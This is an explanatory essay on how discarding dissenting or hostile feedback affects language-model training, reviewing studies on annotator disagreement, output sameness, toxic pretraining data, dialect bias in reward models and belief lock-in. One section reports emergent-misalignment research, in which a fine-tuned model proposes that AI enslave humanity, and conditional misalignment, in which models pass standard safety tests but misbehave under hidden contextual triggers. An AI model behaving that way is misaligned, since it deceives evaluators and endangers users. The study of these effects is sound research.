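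The researchers trained three classifiers from BERT, a small language model. The first learned only the majority label. The second learned the share of votes for each label, so that two votes for "hateful" and one for "offensive" became 67% and 33%. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to make its final prediction.

| | Majority label | Vote shares | One output per annotator |
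|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where annotators agreed | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Accuracy where they disagreed | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on hateful-or-offensive splits | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues blame the drop in accuracy on majority voting and argue that later training can't repair it. But they counted the majority label as correct even on divided posts, so a classifier that had learned the minority's view would have scored worse. Even a perfect model of public opinion would show a similar drop. For example, 60% of people might call a post hateful and 40% offensive. When three random people split two to one over it, the two who agree hold the more popular view only 60% of the time, so a model that always gave the more popular answer would be 60% accurate on such posts.

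Comparing the first two classifiers is a fairer test of the effect of discarding votes, since only one of them lost the minority votes. They were equally accurate, but the one trained on majority labels was more confident when it was wrong. A moderation system that sends only uncertain cases to a human could therefore miss more of its errors. Averaging the annotators' outputs lowered confidence further, but it also reduced accuracy from 45% to 25% on divided posts that the majority called offensive.

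The annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels, which gives some idea of whether they were careless. Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap between two people's highlights as the number of words both marked, divided by the number that either marked. On posts where the annotators split between hateful and offensive, this averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. The people who disagreed had apparently read the same words and judged them differently. But the researchers caution that three annotators per post are too few to separate differing standards from error, because one person in a two-to-one split may have misread the post.

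### Ratings of a chatbot's replies

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined the same question in models that write text. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender for toxicity and four other qualities. Each reply had about three raters, whose ratings differed 85% of the time. The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven models on different versions of the toxicity ratings, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

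| Ratings used in training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each reply | 0.229 |
| The majority rating | 0.158 |
| The first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data. The dataset had 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 replies, and requiring full agreement would have left only about 260 replies.

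Majority voting is better compared with averaging than with keeping every rating, because averaging also gives each reply a single label. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating. If three people rate a reply 4, 4 and 1, the majority rating is 4 whatever the third person thinks, but the average is 3. The experiment therefore supports letting dissenters affect the score, but it gives little reason to keep every rating instead of averaging them.

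Lower toxicity also doesn't mean that a model represents the dissenters. If they had thought the harsh replies were fine, a model that reflected their views better might have been more toxic.

Removing a whole group's ratings would change a model too, though by less. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. But people within each group often disagreed, as they did in the jury learning study.

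Developers can lose dissent through the design of the rating form. When Ali and colleagues reduced their five-point scale to two points and dropped neutral answers, toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242.

### Do models all give the same answers?

If training suppresses minority tastes, we might expect models to answer open-ended requests in much the same way. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 replies to each request from each model. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, and many of their metaphors about time compared it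 to a river.

These figures are high partly because the replies answer the same request. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that replies to the same request typically have a similarity of about 0.7 even when their ideas are quite different, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the sameness.

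Neither team has a usable set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowdworkers but suspected that language models had written most of them. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human answers might also cluster around that metaphor.

The models may also still be able to produce the alternatives. Asking for a metaphor from a poet known for startling imagery made the replies more varied by several measures, although the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise.

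Jiang and colleagues didn't vary how the models were trained, so their study can't show that discarding dissent makes answers more alike. They list pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination from other models' output as possible causes. Strong optimisation can also turn a 70/30 split in votes into nearly uniform replies, even when the developer keeps every vote.

In their other experiment, which bears more directly on feedback, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 replies and compared the average ratings with the scores of existing reward models. The scores matched the ratings less well for replies the annotators disagreed about. They suspect that this is because developers mostly train reward models on examples where people agree.

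That is plausible, but the weaker correlation could also be a statistical effect. Replies that divide people tend to have middling average ratings, and correlations shrink when the ratings are close together. Suppose that average ratings and a reward model's errors each have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between scores and ratings is then 0.71. Among replies whose average ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.5, it falls to 0.45, even though the errors are no larger. To find out whether missing dissent is responsible, researchers would have to train reward models with and without the contested examples and test them on the same replies.

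### Hostile text that made a model easier to control

Developers commonly remove toxic text before pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that this can make toxicity harder to suppress. A language model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so concepts have to share directions. A concept that is rare in the training text may overlap heavily with unrelated ones, which makes it hard to suppress without damaging them. In a toy model with four dimensions, a rare feature overlapped less with others as the researchers added more examples of it.

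They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model with about a billion parameters, on the same filtered web text. For some versions, they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up between 5% and 25% of the mixture. At 25%, simple classifiers applied to the model's activations were about one percentage point better on average at recognising toxic text, and a few parts of the model became especially good at it.

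Li and colleagues used this by steering the model, which means shifting its activations away from the direction associated with toxicity while it writes. They also tried more familiar methods. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups:

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
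| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model worse but made every treatment more effective. Steering worked best with 10% 4chan text. Above that, toxicity rose but stayed below that of the model with no 4chan text. When the model with 4chan text was strongly steered, adversarial prompts drew harmful replies 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the steered model without 4chan text.

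Strong steering did more damage to the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text, so the result for weak steering is more useful. With weak steering, the 4chan model was half as toxic as the other model, with almost no extra damage to that ability. Still, these models were very small by current standards, and the ones trained on 4chan posts were also trained on more text in total, which may explain some of the improvement.

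Filtering pretraining text can still be useful when it removes a specific topic. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats gave a model lasting protection against misuse. Removing toxic text does not seem to protect models in this way. Part of the reason is that a model can be cruel using ordinary words, but it can't easily supply specialist facts it never learned. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) similarly found that removing a subject such as medicine made it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about it. The model only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar, which is simpler than recognising an insult.

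Developers can add good examples as well as remove bad ones. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding invented documents about AI systems that behave well improved a model's conduct more than just filtering out discussion of AI systems that behave badly.

### Harmful examples that spread

Experiments on fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, seem to suggest the opposite. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026), the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers recommended violence, and one proposed that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

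Owain Evans, who worked on the experiments, gave his leading explanation on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* (Qureshi, 2026). A chatbot plays the character of a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning changes what that character does. An assistant who secretly sabotages code but is otherwise kind would be very unusual in the text the model learned from. A generally malicious character is more common there, so the model shifts towards playing one.

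This may explain why 4chan posts were less harmful in pretraining. At that stage, the model learns to predict text by many writers, and nothing marks the abusive ones as the assistant. In fine-tuning, it learns what the assistant itself should write. The experiments also measured different things. Li and colleagues got their best results after suppressing the toxicity, and their untreated 4chan model was more toxic. Betley and colleagues tested their model straight after training it on harmful examples.

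How training examples are labelled also matters. Betley et al., in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that the same insecure code did not cause the wider misconduct if the examples included a harmless motive, such as a class on computer security. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that ordinary secure code didn't cause it either, so coding itself was not the cause.

Li and colleagues also tried labelling as an alternative to their own method. They marked pretraining text with its toxicity and later asked the model for text marked as non-toxic. This lowered the ToxiGen score from 41 to around 20, but on another set of prompts the score only fell from 31 to between 28 and 30.

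A label can also hide a problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested using prompts that excuse the bad behaviour during training, diluting bad examples with good ones, and retraining on good examples afterwards. Each could make a model look safe in standard tests while it still misbehaved in certain contexts. Evans described a model trained on normal recipes mixed with seafood recipes that contained harmful ingredients. It gave sensible advice about making money quickly, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

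For human feedback, the most important question is probably whether training teaches the assistant to write hostile text or only to respond to it. A vote for a cruel reply works like the insecure-code examples, so there is a good case for discarding it. If a user insults the assistant and it answers well, the assistant only has to read the insult, and deleting the exchange removes an example of how to deal with angry people. This reading fits the results but is untested, because no study has put the same hostile text into both stages, with and without labels.

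### Speech that sounds hostile to outsiders

A developer who deletes angry-sounding messages could also delete calm ones written in African American Language. This variety of English, spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada, has its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) notes that outsiders often perceive it as obscene or offensive, and cites research in which toxicity detectors disproportionately flagged tweets written in it.

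Mire and colleagues tested 17 existing reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They used the original texts, which were mostly in what they call White Mainstream English, and versions that software had converted into African American Language. All 17 chose the better reply less often in the converted versions, by an average of four percentage points, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. One model favoured a refusal when the user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured a reply that gave a number when the user asked "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

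The reward models also gave lower scores to converted replies, even when the user had written in African American Language. Awkward conversion may partly explain this, since speakers had rated text from one of the conversion tools about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions, six reward models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no clear difference.

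The loss of accuracy is more worrying than the preference for mainstream replies. Speakers of African American Language don't necessarily want a chatbot to imitate them, and in one study that Mire and colleagues cite, these speakers found such a chatbot less trustworthy. But they presumably want a chatbot to keep a stranger's PIN private however the question is phrased.

Mire and colleagues suggest that the drop in accuracy comes partly from a shortage of African American Language in preference data. They didn't train any reward models themselves, so they can't tell whether filters removed such text or developers never collected it. If filters removed it, developers should loosen them. If developers never collected it, they need to recruit more speakers instead.

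### Lock-in and moral progress

The damage could spread beyond one model if people learn from the model and developers then train on what those people say. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study this loop with a mathematical model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In the model, each person makes noisy measurements of an unknown quantity and also consults an AI system that has learned everybody's beliefs. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier opinion, so they count the same evidence twice.

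Qiu and colleagues proved that beliefs settle on the truth if n × λ₁ × λ₂ is at most 1, where n is the number of people, λ₁ is how much the AI system trusts each of them, and λ₂ is how much each of them trusts the AI system. If the product is greater than 1, beliefs almost certainly never settle on the truth. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 whenever both trust values exceed 0.1.

In this model, the AI system keeps everyone's opinion and weights them all equally. Keeping dissent therefore offers no protection if people's opinions already echo the AI system's. Developers would also have to avoid counting the system's opinion twice, perhaps by asking people what they think before showing them its answer.

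The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model. The copies held opinions on political and social topics and repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised the group's views. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme. But the instructions told the copies how much to trust the authority, and real people argue with each other and check facts elsewhere.

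Evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages over a year of WildChat conversations. Variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at all three points where a new version of a model replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary. It also concerns which subjects people raised, and someone can stop mentioning religion to a chatbot without changing their beliefs.

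The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's 2014 lecture, *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*, gives a historical reason to worry about losing dissent. Drawing on Britain's abolition of slavery, she argues that power biases people's moral reasoning in their own favour, so the powerful seldom correct themselves by reasoning alone. In her account, it took contention, including mass petitions and resistance by enslaved people, to make them face claims they had been able to ignore.

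If Anderson is right, a majority vote is least trustworthy when the majority benefits from the practice being judged. A panel made up mostly of slave owners could have agreed that slavery was acceptable, and a filter based on agreement would have removed the only annotator who objected. A filter that removes angry feedback could also discard the objections of the people the practice harmed.

But developers can't use her argument to decide which angry people to believe. Defenders of slavery also campaigned passionately, and we call abolition progress because we judge its supporters were right. Abolitionists also didn't depend on anyone recording their opinions in a dataset, and people whose feedback a developer deletes can still publish, strike and vote.

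Her history therefore supports keeping minority objections where people can find them, but it can't show that deleting them from training data would slow moral progress. For that to happen, people would also have to rely on AI systems so heavily for their moral views that protest elsewhere no longer reached them. Qiu and colleagues' formula gives the amount of trust that would be enough in a simplified world, but nobody has measured those levels of trust for real users and chatbots.
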